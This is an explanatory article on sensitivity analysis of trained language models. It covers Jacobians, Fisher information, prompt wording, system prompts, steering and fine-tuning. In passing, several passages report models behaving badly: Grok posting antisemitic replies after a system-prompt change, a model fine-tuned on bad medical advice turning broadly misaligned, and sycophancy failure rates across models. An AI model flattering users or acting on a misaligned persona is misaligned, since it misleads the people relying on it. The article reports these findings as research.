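# Sensitivity analysis of trained AI models: finding the inputs, settings and parameters that most change their output

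## Control points in a trained model and what it means to be sensitive to them

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much a system's output changes when something that feeds into it changes. In a trained AI model, a control point is anything a person can change that may alter the output, such as the wording of the prompt, the default settings, the intermediate values the model computes, its learned weights or its training data. A sensitivity measure gives each control point a score that estimates, usually from a derivative, how much the output would change.

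A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, too many to test one at a time. If a fast calculation could pick out the few that matter, engineers would know where to fine-tune and auditors would know where to look. But "matter" has several meanings, and a control point that scores high by one can score low by another.

### How a prompt becomes a probability distribution

Most of the research concerns large language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every token that could come next. Press (2025) summarises the steps in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers transforms these vectors, one layer after another. A final matrix converts the last vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. By Press's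 figures, a small academic model has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and about 6.7 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights). Press estimates that the largest models of 2025 have 400 to 800 billion parameters.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

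Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, normally set to 1. Suppose the prompt is "The food was" and the vocabulary has only three words, "excellent", "fine" and "terrible", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Lowering T to 0.5 shifts probability toward "excellent", giving 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the probability of a whole response is the product of these successive token probabilities. "Output distribution" can therefore refer to the next token or to complete answers.

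Each layer between the first vector and the last adds to a running vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the new vector as the old one plus an attention term and a feed-forward term. The attention term comes from several "heads", which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately. The running vector and the other intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same.

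A language model is therefore a function, p = f(x, s, θ), where x is the prompt, s the default settings, θ the weights and p the output distribution. To measure how far p has moved, researchers mostly use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree on every token, and it grows as q gives lower probability to tokens that p favours. It is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. In the restaurant example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the distribution by 0.16 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.12 nats, so the order matters and KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

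The other basic tool is the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each number that could change. Each slope is the rate at which a chosen output, such as the log probability of "excellent", changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes all the slopes in a single backward pass, using about three times the compute of a forward run by Press's rule of thumb. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a language model as a function of many variables and estimate the change in a token's log probability as the gradient times the change in the vectors that represent the prompt. The estimate is good for small changes. A small change to a weight or an activation is easy to define, but *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) points out that there is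 no unique way to define a small change to a sentence.

### Where a person can intervene

*SteerVLM* (2025) sorts existing methods by whether they act on weights, the prompt, token embeddings or activations. Default settings and training data belong on the list too, since operators and developers change both.

Input tokens are the control point available to every user. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) scored the words of a text by how much they influenced the political label that LLaMA-3.2, a small open model from Meta, would give a person. It traced the label "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Trivial rewording can also swing a model's performance. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) measured this effect in 50 open models and found that larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning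 were less sensitive to rewording.

Defaults are whatever the operator has fixed before the user types anything. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting antisemitic replies on X. According to xAI's statement, which appears in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update had restored some old lines in Grok's instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers found the lines responsible by removing pieces and watching what changed, a method called ablation. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

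The chat template, the fixed set of markers that separates the user's turns from the model's, is also a default. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how models respond to harmful requests with the full template and with parts of it removed. Some of the models had become less safe through distillation (training on another model's outputs). Changing the template substantially changed how much less safe they appeared, though no single marker accounted for this.

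Some leading models no longer let users adjust sampling temperature, once the textbook example of an adjustable default. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0 and warned of looping and weaker mathematics at lower values. Google ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a request to Claude Opus 5 with a non-default temperature returns an error. Anthropic does let users adjust "effort", which governs how much a model reasons before it answers. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the default effort went from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on the next version, so developers who never changed the setting get a lower one after upgrading.

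Only people who have the model itself can change its weights, whether a single number, an attention head or a whole layer. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that switching off a small set of heads in SmolLM3, a small open model, raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%.

A training example affects a model's output indirectly, through the weights it helped to set. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a model that was trained on bad medical advice and became misaligned well beyond medicine, with a broad misalignment rate of about 21%. This behavior was also sensitive to the model's activations. The researchers found a direction in the activations that corresponded to the misaligned persona. Removing that component while the model ran lowered the rate to about 10%, whereas removing random directions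 left it near 22%.

### Ways of changing a trained model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An optimiser repeatedly computes the gradient of the error on those examples and moves the weights a small step against it. Developers can train every weight or train a chosen subset and freeze the rest. The trainability of that subset is how much useful change training it alone produces.

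LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, it trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, although adding BA to W can still change every entry.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes how researchers in early work obtained this vector by running a model on opposing prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue that prompting and steering both change how strongly the model believes in a concept, prompting by supplying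 evidence and steering by shifting the belief the model starts with.

Editing directly changes the weight matrices, often to replace one fact with another. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) treats editing and steering as two families of methods with a common theoretical basis.

Unlearning aims to remove the effect of particular training data, such as somebody's home address, and keep everything else. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the natural standard is a model retrained from scratch without the data. Retraining a large model is too expensive, so practitioners modify the one they have.

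These methods have more in common than their names suggest. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit three of them into one formula for a layer that turns a vector h into a vector h′:

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The vector b is a constant the layer adds, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the intervention. Fine-tuning a chosen layer changes both W and b, LoRA changes only W, and steering changes only b. All three shift the activation passed to the rest of the network, so they can be compared on one scale.

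### Four meanings of "high leverage"

People who call part of a model high-leverage may mean any of four things: that removing it breaks the model, that a small change to it changes the output, that training it can produce a desired change, or that the desired change doesn't affect other behaviour.

Bread is an example of how the answers can differ. Without yeast, the dough doesn't rise. But few people would notice five per cent more yeast, and changing the amount of yeast won't make the bread saltier. A loaf without salt still rises, but an extra pinch is easy to taste, and a baker who wants saltier bread adjusts the salt. Salt also slows the yeast, so adding a lot makes the loaf denser as well as saltier.

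Removal tests on models need a control, because taking out any large set of parts does some harm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, the small sets of heads and MLP blocks that attribution scores identify as responsible for a task. They switched off each task's circuit and compared the damage with that from a random set of the same size and make-up. For most of their six tasks, switching off the circuit did more damage. But switching off another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as switching off the task's own, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. Without most of these components, a model does badly at almost anything, so they are poor candidates for a targeted change. Removing a part can also help, as the SmolLM3 result shows.

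Removing a value can affect the output far more than changing it slightly, partly because the softmax function is nearly flat when one logit is much larger than the rest. In a vocabulary of two tokens with logits 10 and 0, the first token has a probability of 99.995%. Raising its logit by 0.1 changes that probability by less than one part in 100,000, while setting the logit to zero lowers it to 50%.

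Tests that involve training give different answers again. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two tests on a model that learned to score relevance. One test trained everything except a given component, and the other trained only that component and the MLPs. Some regions improved the model in the second test, yet leaving them out in the first barely hurt performance, presumably because other regions could learn the same thing. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that those regions were unimportant. The opposite also occurs. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) found that removing certain individual weights ruins a model, but training only those weights fails.

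A change that achieves its intended effect can also make the model worse in other ways, which is off-target change. Xu and colleagues use a restaurant review to separate the intended effect from the off-target one. "Preference" is the tendency to write a favourable review over an unfavourable one, and "utility" is the ability to write a readable review of either kind. Whether the intervention was single-layer fine-tuning, LoRA or steering, preference at first rose in proportion to its strength and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and declined as the strength grew. If the push towards praise is too strong, the output degenerates into something like "food food wonderful ???". Qian and colleagues express the same trade-off as a single score for unlearning, J = G − D, where G is the gain in forgetting and D is the collateral damage.

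Researchers can answer the question about small changes directly and with little compute by using a gradient or Fisher information, which estimates the KL divergence that a small change would cause. Much of the interest in these scores comes from the hope that they can also be used to answer the other questions, which raises three issues. The first is whether a score computed at a single setting predicts the effect of a realistically sized change. The second is whether high-scoring points are good places to fine-tune, edit or steer. The third is whether auditors and red teams (people who attack a model on purpose to find its failures) could use the scores to decide where to look first.

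## The Jacobian: how inputs and default settings move the output

A gradient describes how one output responds to many inputs. A language model's final vector has thousands of numbers, and describing how all of them respond takes a whole table of slopes, the Jacobian. For the token at position t, the columns stand for the numbers in its embedding xₜ (the vector that the lookup table supplies for that token) and the rows for the numbers in the model's final vector y. Each entry is the rate at which one output number rises as one input number rises:

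Jₜ = ∂y / ∂xₜ

Every token in the prompt has its own Jacobian. In Llama 3.2 3B, the vectors have 3,072 numbers, so each Jacobian is a matrix with about 9.4 million entries.

### How far a nudge can stretch

A two-number example shows how to boil such a matrix down. Suppose the Jacobian is

J = [ 3 1 ; 1 3 ]

Raising both input numbers by 0.01 raises both outputs by 0.04, so the output change is four times as long as the input change. Raising one input by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 moves each output by only 0.02, so the change doubles in length. Changes in all other directions are stretched by a factor between 2 and 4. The factors 4 and 2 are the singular values of J. Its singular vectors are the input directions that produce these factors and the output directions they turn into. If a token's largest singular value is high, a tiny change to its embedding in at least one direction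 moves the output a lot.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computed matrices of this kind for open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and found that only a few singular values in each were large. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B's top prediction for the next word is "most". The leading input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the leading output directions to "most" and "one". Golden froze the attention weights and other nonlinear parts of the model at their values for that prompt, so these matrices differ from ordinary Jacobians. They reproduce the model's output to about one part in a million, which the ordinary Jacobian can't do. But they leave out how attention would shift if a word changed, so they are better for explaining an output the model has already produced than for predicting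 a new one.

A Jacobian also applies to only one prompt. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) tries to get round this by taking Jacobians with respect to middle-layer activations and averaging them over 1,000 prompts, to find which words an activation generally disposes the model to say. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the average can differ greatly from the individual Jacobians. If a nudge raises a logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the logit on every prompt. Averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across prompts and token positions, so a low average score doesn't mean that the model is insensitive to a direction.

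### Jacobian Scopes

Computing a full Jacobian takes one backward pass for every number in the final vector. Liu and colleagues avoid this in *Jacobian Scopes* by choosing a single direction v in the final vector and measuring only the movement along it:

Influenceₜ = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

In the two-number example, v = (1, 0) selects the first output. Then vᵀJ is (3, 1), which has length 3.16, so a nudge of length 0.01 can move the first output by at most 0.0316. This is because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and equals it only when they point the same way. One backward pass gives the score for every token in the prompt. For one example, this took 0.027 seconds on a workstation graphics card, less than the 0.069 seconds for the forward pass, because the calculation does not compute slopes for the weights.

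The three Scopes differ only in their choice of v. Semantic Scope uses the row of the output matrix that produces one chosen token's logit. This is the version that traced the label "liberal" to the word "Columbia". On an instruction written like a system prompt, it traced "truthful" mainly to the word "deceive", and "nice" to "argue". Because the score is a length, it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether "deceive" made "truthful" more or less likely.

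Fisher Scope covers the whole distribution. It uses the Fisher information matrix to find v, the direction in which a small movement of the final vector causes the largest KL divergence. Liu and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-3.2 3B's translation of Dante's *Inferno*. It attributed the English "world" to a single Italian word, "mondo". Where the Italian had no word-for-word equivalent and many English phrasings were plausible, the influence spread over several Italian words. Semantic Scope would have had to pick one of those phrasings arbitrarily. In the 1B model, a single direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, and ten directions for about 65%. Even so, using 256 directions ranked the tokens only slightly better than using one.

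Temperature Scope measures confidence, and its v is the direction of y. Lengthening y multiplies every logit by the same factor, so doubling its length has the same effect as halving the temperature. Liu and colleagues recommend this Scope for forecasting number series. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series, earlier stretches that resembled the latest one scored highest. On a random walk, which has no pattern, recent numbers mattered most, though some chance resemblances also scored highly.

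To test the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct next word fell. They used 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word depends on the whole passage, and 1,000 German–English translations. They compared the Scopes with two older gradient methods. Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the embedding, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at 20 points on a path from a blank prompt to the real one. The table shows some of the results, each combining the falls at the three removal rates. A larger figure means the method found tokens the model relied on more.

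| Method | LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.70 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.81 | 1.20 |

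Across six models and two datasets, the best Scope beat the best older method in 10 of 12 comparisons, with one loss and one inconclusive result. This count slightly overstates the Scopes' advantage, because it compares the best of three Scopes with the best of two older methods, and both were chosen on the same passages used for the comparison. Most of the margins are small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random removal. More surprisingly, Fisher and Temperature Scopes, which never use the correct word, mostly matched or beat the methods that do.

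Deleting a word is a large change, so the test also gives some evidence that slopes at a single point can rank the effects of large changes. The strength of that evidence depends on what replaces the deleted words. When they were replaced with padding tokens instead of zeros, a Scope came first or joint first in all 12 comparisons. But in Gemma-3 1B, on the translation task, removing random tokens scored 0.85 and removing the best-chosen tokens scored only 1.04.

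### Why rewording a prompt changes the answer

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also appears in an explanation of prompt sensitivity that Liu and Chu presented at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in 2026. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let g be the gradient of a token's log probability at h₀. Their estimate of the change in log probability, the gradient times the difference, is a first-order Taylor expansion, and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how large it can be:

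Δ log p ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Liu and Chu measured both factors layer by layer in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They put the same multiple-choice questions into 12 templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance between prompts grew from nearly zero to about 70, so the product rose. An image classifier that they trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together. They conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the same meaning, and that this is why the bound never gets low enough to guarantee that the two answers agree.

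These distances can't be compared directly with those from the image classifier. Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, whereas a distance of 70 is possible only between unscaled vectors. Each layer of a language model adds to the running vector, so some of the apparent dispersal may just be the vectors getting longer.

A high upper bound is compatible with a large change in the output or none. Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.5 and the two prompts are 70 apart, which gives a bound of 35 nats. If the difference between the prompts is at right angles to the gradient, the estimated change is zero. Most directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a difference in a random direction would typically give an estimated change of about 0.6 nats. A low bound is more informative, because a bound of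 0.01 nats would mean that the two prompts give almost the same probability, as far as the linear approximation holds. The bound ignores the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion, so the true change could exceed it.

Liu and Chu got better evidence by intervening in the model. They ran one prompt and, at a chosen layer, replaced its vector with the one from the other prompt, which cut the distance there to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they did this a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 halfway through and to 0.73 at three quarters. Some of that fall is inevitable, because the remaining layers then start from partly identical inputs, but the result still shows that the distance between the vectors accounts for much of the gap in log probability. The bound also tracked an existing measure of how inconsistently models answer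 across templates, although each model family had only two or three sizes to compare.

Typos usually moved the vectors most, probably because a misspelt word breaks up into unfamiliar tokens. Stray spaces and punctuation came next, then paraphrases. In all but two of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in logits than the question did. This is less worrying than it sounds, because some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option, so the next token should differ.

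The same kind of bound can also be used in reverse, to give a safety margin. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, estimate how far the final vector can move before the probabilities shift by more than a set amount, and treat a wide margin as a sign of a stable prediction. I would read the margin differently, because in their own results, across 309 varied prompts, it had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the model spread its probability and −0.40 with the top logit's lead over the runner-up. When thousands of tokens share the probability, no single token's probability can change by much, but a small movement of the vector may be enough to change which token ranks first.

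### Words and system prompts have no small changes

All of these scores describe a slight change to a token, which nobody can make because the lookup table has only one vector per token, and a vector slightly away from the one for "excellent" doesn't correspond to any word. The mathematics fits system prompts even less well. Operators add, delete and replace whole paragraphs, so the old and new prompts have different numbers of tokens and their embeddings don't line up for subtraction. For example, *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests how often models refuse biological research questions, has a condition with no system prompt.

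Sampling temperature is the exception, because it is a continuous number. In the restaurant example, the slope of the log probability at T = 1 predicts that lowering T to 0.95 will raise the probability of "excellent" from 66.5% to 67.9%, and the true figure is 68.0%. Even at T = 0.5, the prediction is 82% and the true figure is 87%. Users can no longer adjust the temperature of some leading models.

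Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace the derivative with an experiment. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, needs no access to the weights. It requires only a way to collect answers from the model and a second tool that turns text into vectors. For each token in the prompt, it works as follows:

1. Swap the token for one of its nearest neighbours in meaning, such as "meal" for "food".
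2. Collect many answers to the original prompt and many to the altered one.
3. Turn the answers into vectors and measure how similar they are, both within each set and between the two sets.
4. Compute the energy distance, which is twice the average difference between the sets minus the average difference within each, and a p-value for it.
5. Repeat with other neighbours and average the results.

Sampling many answers matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently by chance. If the "meal" answers differ from the "food" answers no more than the "food" answers differ among themselves, the swap had no detectable effect. Comparing meanings keeps a change in word order from counting as a change in advice.

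This method needs many queries. A 50-token prompt with five neighbours per token and 20 answers per version would need 5,020 answers, whereas Jacobian Scopes needs one backward pass. The swaps also vary in size because some tokens have a close synonym and others don't, so a high score may reflect a clumsy replacement.

In Rauba and colleagues' legal contract example, "agreement" and "California" had large effects on the output and "governed" had little effect. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which they take as confirmation that the model was stable. But a small sample can miss a real effect, so a doctor would want to know how large a change the test could have detected. Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words of the clinical prompt by sensitivity in seven models and found little agreement. The rank correlation between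 GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. Either the models rely on different words or the scores are noisy, and comparing repeated runs of the same model would help show which. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that a word with a large effect in one model will have a large effect in another.

### How much default settings change behaviour

The same approach works for a whole system prompt, by changing it and comparing the effect with the variation between reruns. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Under a baseline system prompt, failure rates across 390 scenarios ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A prompt telling the models to prioritise accuracy cut these rates by far more than the 3 to 5 points by which they varied between reruns. But it also made the models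 fail more often on a second set of 110 scenarios, which tested whether they could give users the validation they deserved. In a smaller test, even a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth made two of four models worse at giving deserved validation.

A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without improving its judgement. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The prompts mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Clearer prompts led to more refusals but did not reliably improve that ability. A KL divergence or a sensitivity score would be large whether a prompt had changed the models' willingness to refuse or their ability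 to tell the requests apart.

Many changes to a system prompt have very little effect. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about a user, swapped a ChatGPT-style system prompt for ones modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. On 50 samples, GPT-5.2's sycophancy failure rate was 58% under all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast failed every time under each prompt, so their scores could have improved but not worsened. These prompts were general-purpose instructions, whereas the one in *FIGS* addressed the behaviour being measured. Long passages of a system prompt may therefore have little influence on a given behaviour while one relevant sentence has a lot.

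Templates can matter as much as instructions. *Augur* (2026), a system for rehearsing how people will react to product and policy decisions, compared three models under two prompts. With the deployed product's prompt, the models got 54.5% to 72.7% of the answers right. With a generic prompt, accuracy fell sharply, in one model from 73% to zero. The test had only 11 cases, and the models failed mostly by recommending actions outside the five permitted options, so the drop reflects format errors more than poor judgement. The model whose accuracy changed most had been fine-tuned on the product's prompt, which tied the format of its answers to that wording.

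## Fisher information: sensitivity measured on the output distribution

The distance a vector moves is a poor guide to how much the output changes. Adding 5 to every logit moves the logits a long way, but softmax turns them into exactly the same probabilities as before. Fisher information avoids this problem by measuring sensitivity as KL divergence. For a small change δ, it gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The change can be to weights, activations, embeddings or logits. F is the Fisher information matrix, with one row and one column for each number that can change. If only one number can change, F is a single number, and the KL divergence is about half of F times the square of the change.

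### Why the effect grows with the square of the change

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.7 and its logit rises slightly. Its log probability rises by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 per unit of logit, and every other token's log probability falls by 0.7 per unit. To first order, KL divergence is minus the average of these changes, weighted by the original probabilities. That average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, so the KL divergence is zero to first order.

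They cancel in every model, because probabilities always add up to 1. Let g be the gradient of log p(z), where z is a possible output. Multiplying p by the gradient of log p gives the gradient of p, so

E[g] = Σ p(z) ∇log p(z) = ∇ Σ p(z) = ∇1 = 0

A shorter argument is that KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so "no change" is a minimum, where the slope is zero.

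The next term in the expansion depends on the curvature of the valley. Differentiating Σ p(z) = 1 a second time shows that this curvature is the average product of the gradients:

F = E[g gᵀ]

The average is over outputs drawn from the model's own distribution. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for any distribution that varies smoothly with its parameters. For the token with probability 0.7, F = 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The predicted KL divergence from raising its logit by 0.1 is therefore ½ × 0.21 × 0.1² = 0.00105 nats, and the exact figure is about 0.00104. For an increase of 1, the prediction is 0.105 nats and the exact figure is 0.090. Predictions for larger changes can be much less accurate. In an example from *The cost of useful natural gradient updates* (2026), the prediction from exact Fisher information is 0.1 nats and the true figure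 is 12.6.

For a single logit, F equals p(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. F is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and falls to about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Because p changes with the prompt, each value of F applies to only one prompt, as with a Jacobian.

When several logits change at once, *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) gives the Fisher matrix as F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of token probabilities. If δ is the vector of logit changes, δᵀFδ is their variance, weighted by those probabilities. In the restaurant example, the probabilities of "excellent", "fine" and "terrible" are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Raising the first logit by 0.1 and lowering the last by 0.1 gives a variance of 0.0042 and a predicted KL of 0.0021 nats, which matches the exact figure to four decimal places. Raising all three by 0.1 gives a variance of zero, which is correct because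 the probabilities don't change.

### Shortcuts for large models

The full Fisher information matrix has an entry for every pair of a model's weights. For a model with 6.7 billion weights, that is about 45 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

The most common approximation keeps only the diagonal, which gives each weight a separate score and ignores how weights interact. This can produce errors. For the three restaurant logits, the diagonal entries are 0.223, 0.185 and 0.082, so using the diagonal alone gives a predicted KL of 0.0024 nats when all three logits rise by 0.1. The true figure is zero, because the negative off-diagonal entries cancel the diagonal's contribution.

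Researchers usually estimate the Fisher diagonal by averaging squared gradients over a few hundred or a few thousand examples, according to *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025). Adam, a widely used optimiser, already keeps a running average of squared gradients during training. Li and colleagues used this running average instead, which needs no extra computation, and it performed about as well in five applications. An auditor can do this only if the developer has kept the running average and will share it.

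A less drastic approximation keeps the interactions within each layer and drops those between layers. *Closed-Form Fisher-Guided Compression-Rate Allocation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses Fisher information to decide how much to compress each layer. It calls this layer-by-layer approximation the standard approach and states that it assumes interactions between layers are negligible.

Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, tested that assumption. They approximated the whole Fisher matrix, including the parts that link different layers, as a sum of products of much smaller matrices. They then compressed four models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters by rounding weights to 4 bits or removing half of them. Compressing two strongly linked kinds of layer together did more damage than the combined damage from compressing each alone, and the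 links in the matrix predicted which pairs would be damaged most.

Some of that extra damage may come from measuring it in perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10, and compressing either of two layers adds 0.2 to its loss. Each compression alone raises perplexity by 2.2. If the layers don't interact, compressing both adds 0.4 to the loss and raises perplexity by 4.9, which is 0.5 more than the sum. Measuring the loss itself would avoid this problem. The approximation is also rough. On a network with 8,000 parameters, small enough to compute the true curvature, it explained at most 42% of the variation.

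Pang and colleagues average the diagonal over each layer, reducing millions of scores to one, to choose which layers to fine-tune. In two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, the average was generally high in the early layers, fell towards the later ones and rose again at the end. They also found a substitute that takes less computation and needs no gradients, the similarity between the vector entering a layer and the vector leaving it. Across four models and two tasks, its rank correlation with the Fisher score was between −0.76 and −0.91, so the layers that changed the vector's direction most tended to have the highest scores. But an average hides how sensitivity is spread within a layer. A layer in which every weight scores 1 has the same average as one in which one weight in a million scores a million and the rest score zero. The difference matters because removing a single weight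 can ruin some models.

The empirical Fisher replaces the model's own outputs with the answers in a dataset. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) points out that this takes almost no extra computation if gradients are already being computed. However, it changes what the score means. For the earlier token with probability 0.7, the empirical Fisher is 0.3² = 0.09 if the dataset always has that token as the answer, and 0.7² = 0.49 if it never does. It equals the true value of 0.21 only if the token is the answer 70% of the time, that is, if the model's probabilities match the data.

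The gap between the true and empirical Fisher information is widest when a model is confidently wrong. If the model gives 99% to a token that is never the answer, the true value for that logit is 0.0099 and the empirical value is 0.98, about 99 times as high. A weight can therefore get a high empirical score because the model is wrong about the examples, even if changing the weight would barely move the output distribution.

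*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that the conditions under which the two versions agree are unlikely to occur in practice. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) acknowledges this criticism but still treats the empirical version as practical for teaching a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Readers can't rely on the name to tell which version a paper uses. Pang and colleagues call theirs "empirical", the compression paper calls its version "observed" Fisher information, and Yusupov and colleagues mostly write "Fisher matrix", but all three use the answers in a dataset.

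### Rewriting a model can reverse the ranking of its weights

Even an exact score for a single weight depends on how the model is written. Suppose two weights, a and b, affect the output only through their product, which is the logit of the token with probability 0.7. The slope of the logit with respect to a is b, so the score of a is 0.21 × b². Likewise, the score of b is 0.21 × a².

| | a | b | a × b | Score of a | Score of b |
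|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Rewritten | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0021 | 21 |

Both versions compute the same function. But in the second, the score of a is 100 times smaller and the score of b is 100 times larger, so the scores of two equally sensitive weights now differ by a factor of 10,000.

Language models contain many such products. In an attention head, a value matrix selects what to copy from earlier tokens, and an output matrix writes the result into the running vector. If the value matrix and any constants added to its output are multiplied by 10, and the output matrix is divided by 10, the model behaves identically. The factor can differ from row to row, so comparing weights within the same matrix doesn't solve the problem.

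Yusupov and colleagues found that value matrices had the highest Fisher scores in their OPT and Qwen models, and that compressing these matrices did the most damage for their size. Rescaling the matrices would cut those scores by a factor of 100 but wouldn't change the damage from 4-bit rounding, because the rounding errors scale with the weights. The agreement between score and damage therefore depends on how these models store their weights, and a developer could remove this agreement without changing the models' behaviour.

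Fisher scores rank weights by how much the output would move if each weight changed by the same small amount, which is the right ranking for someone who plans to add equal amounts of noise to every weight. For changes proportional to a weight's size, the right score is the Fisher score times the square of the weight. This gives a and b equal scores of 0.21 in both versions, but it only corrects for rescaling. An engineer can also rewrite a head so that each new value weight is a mixture of several old ones, and then the highest-scoring weight in one version may have no counterpart in the other.

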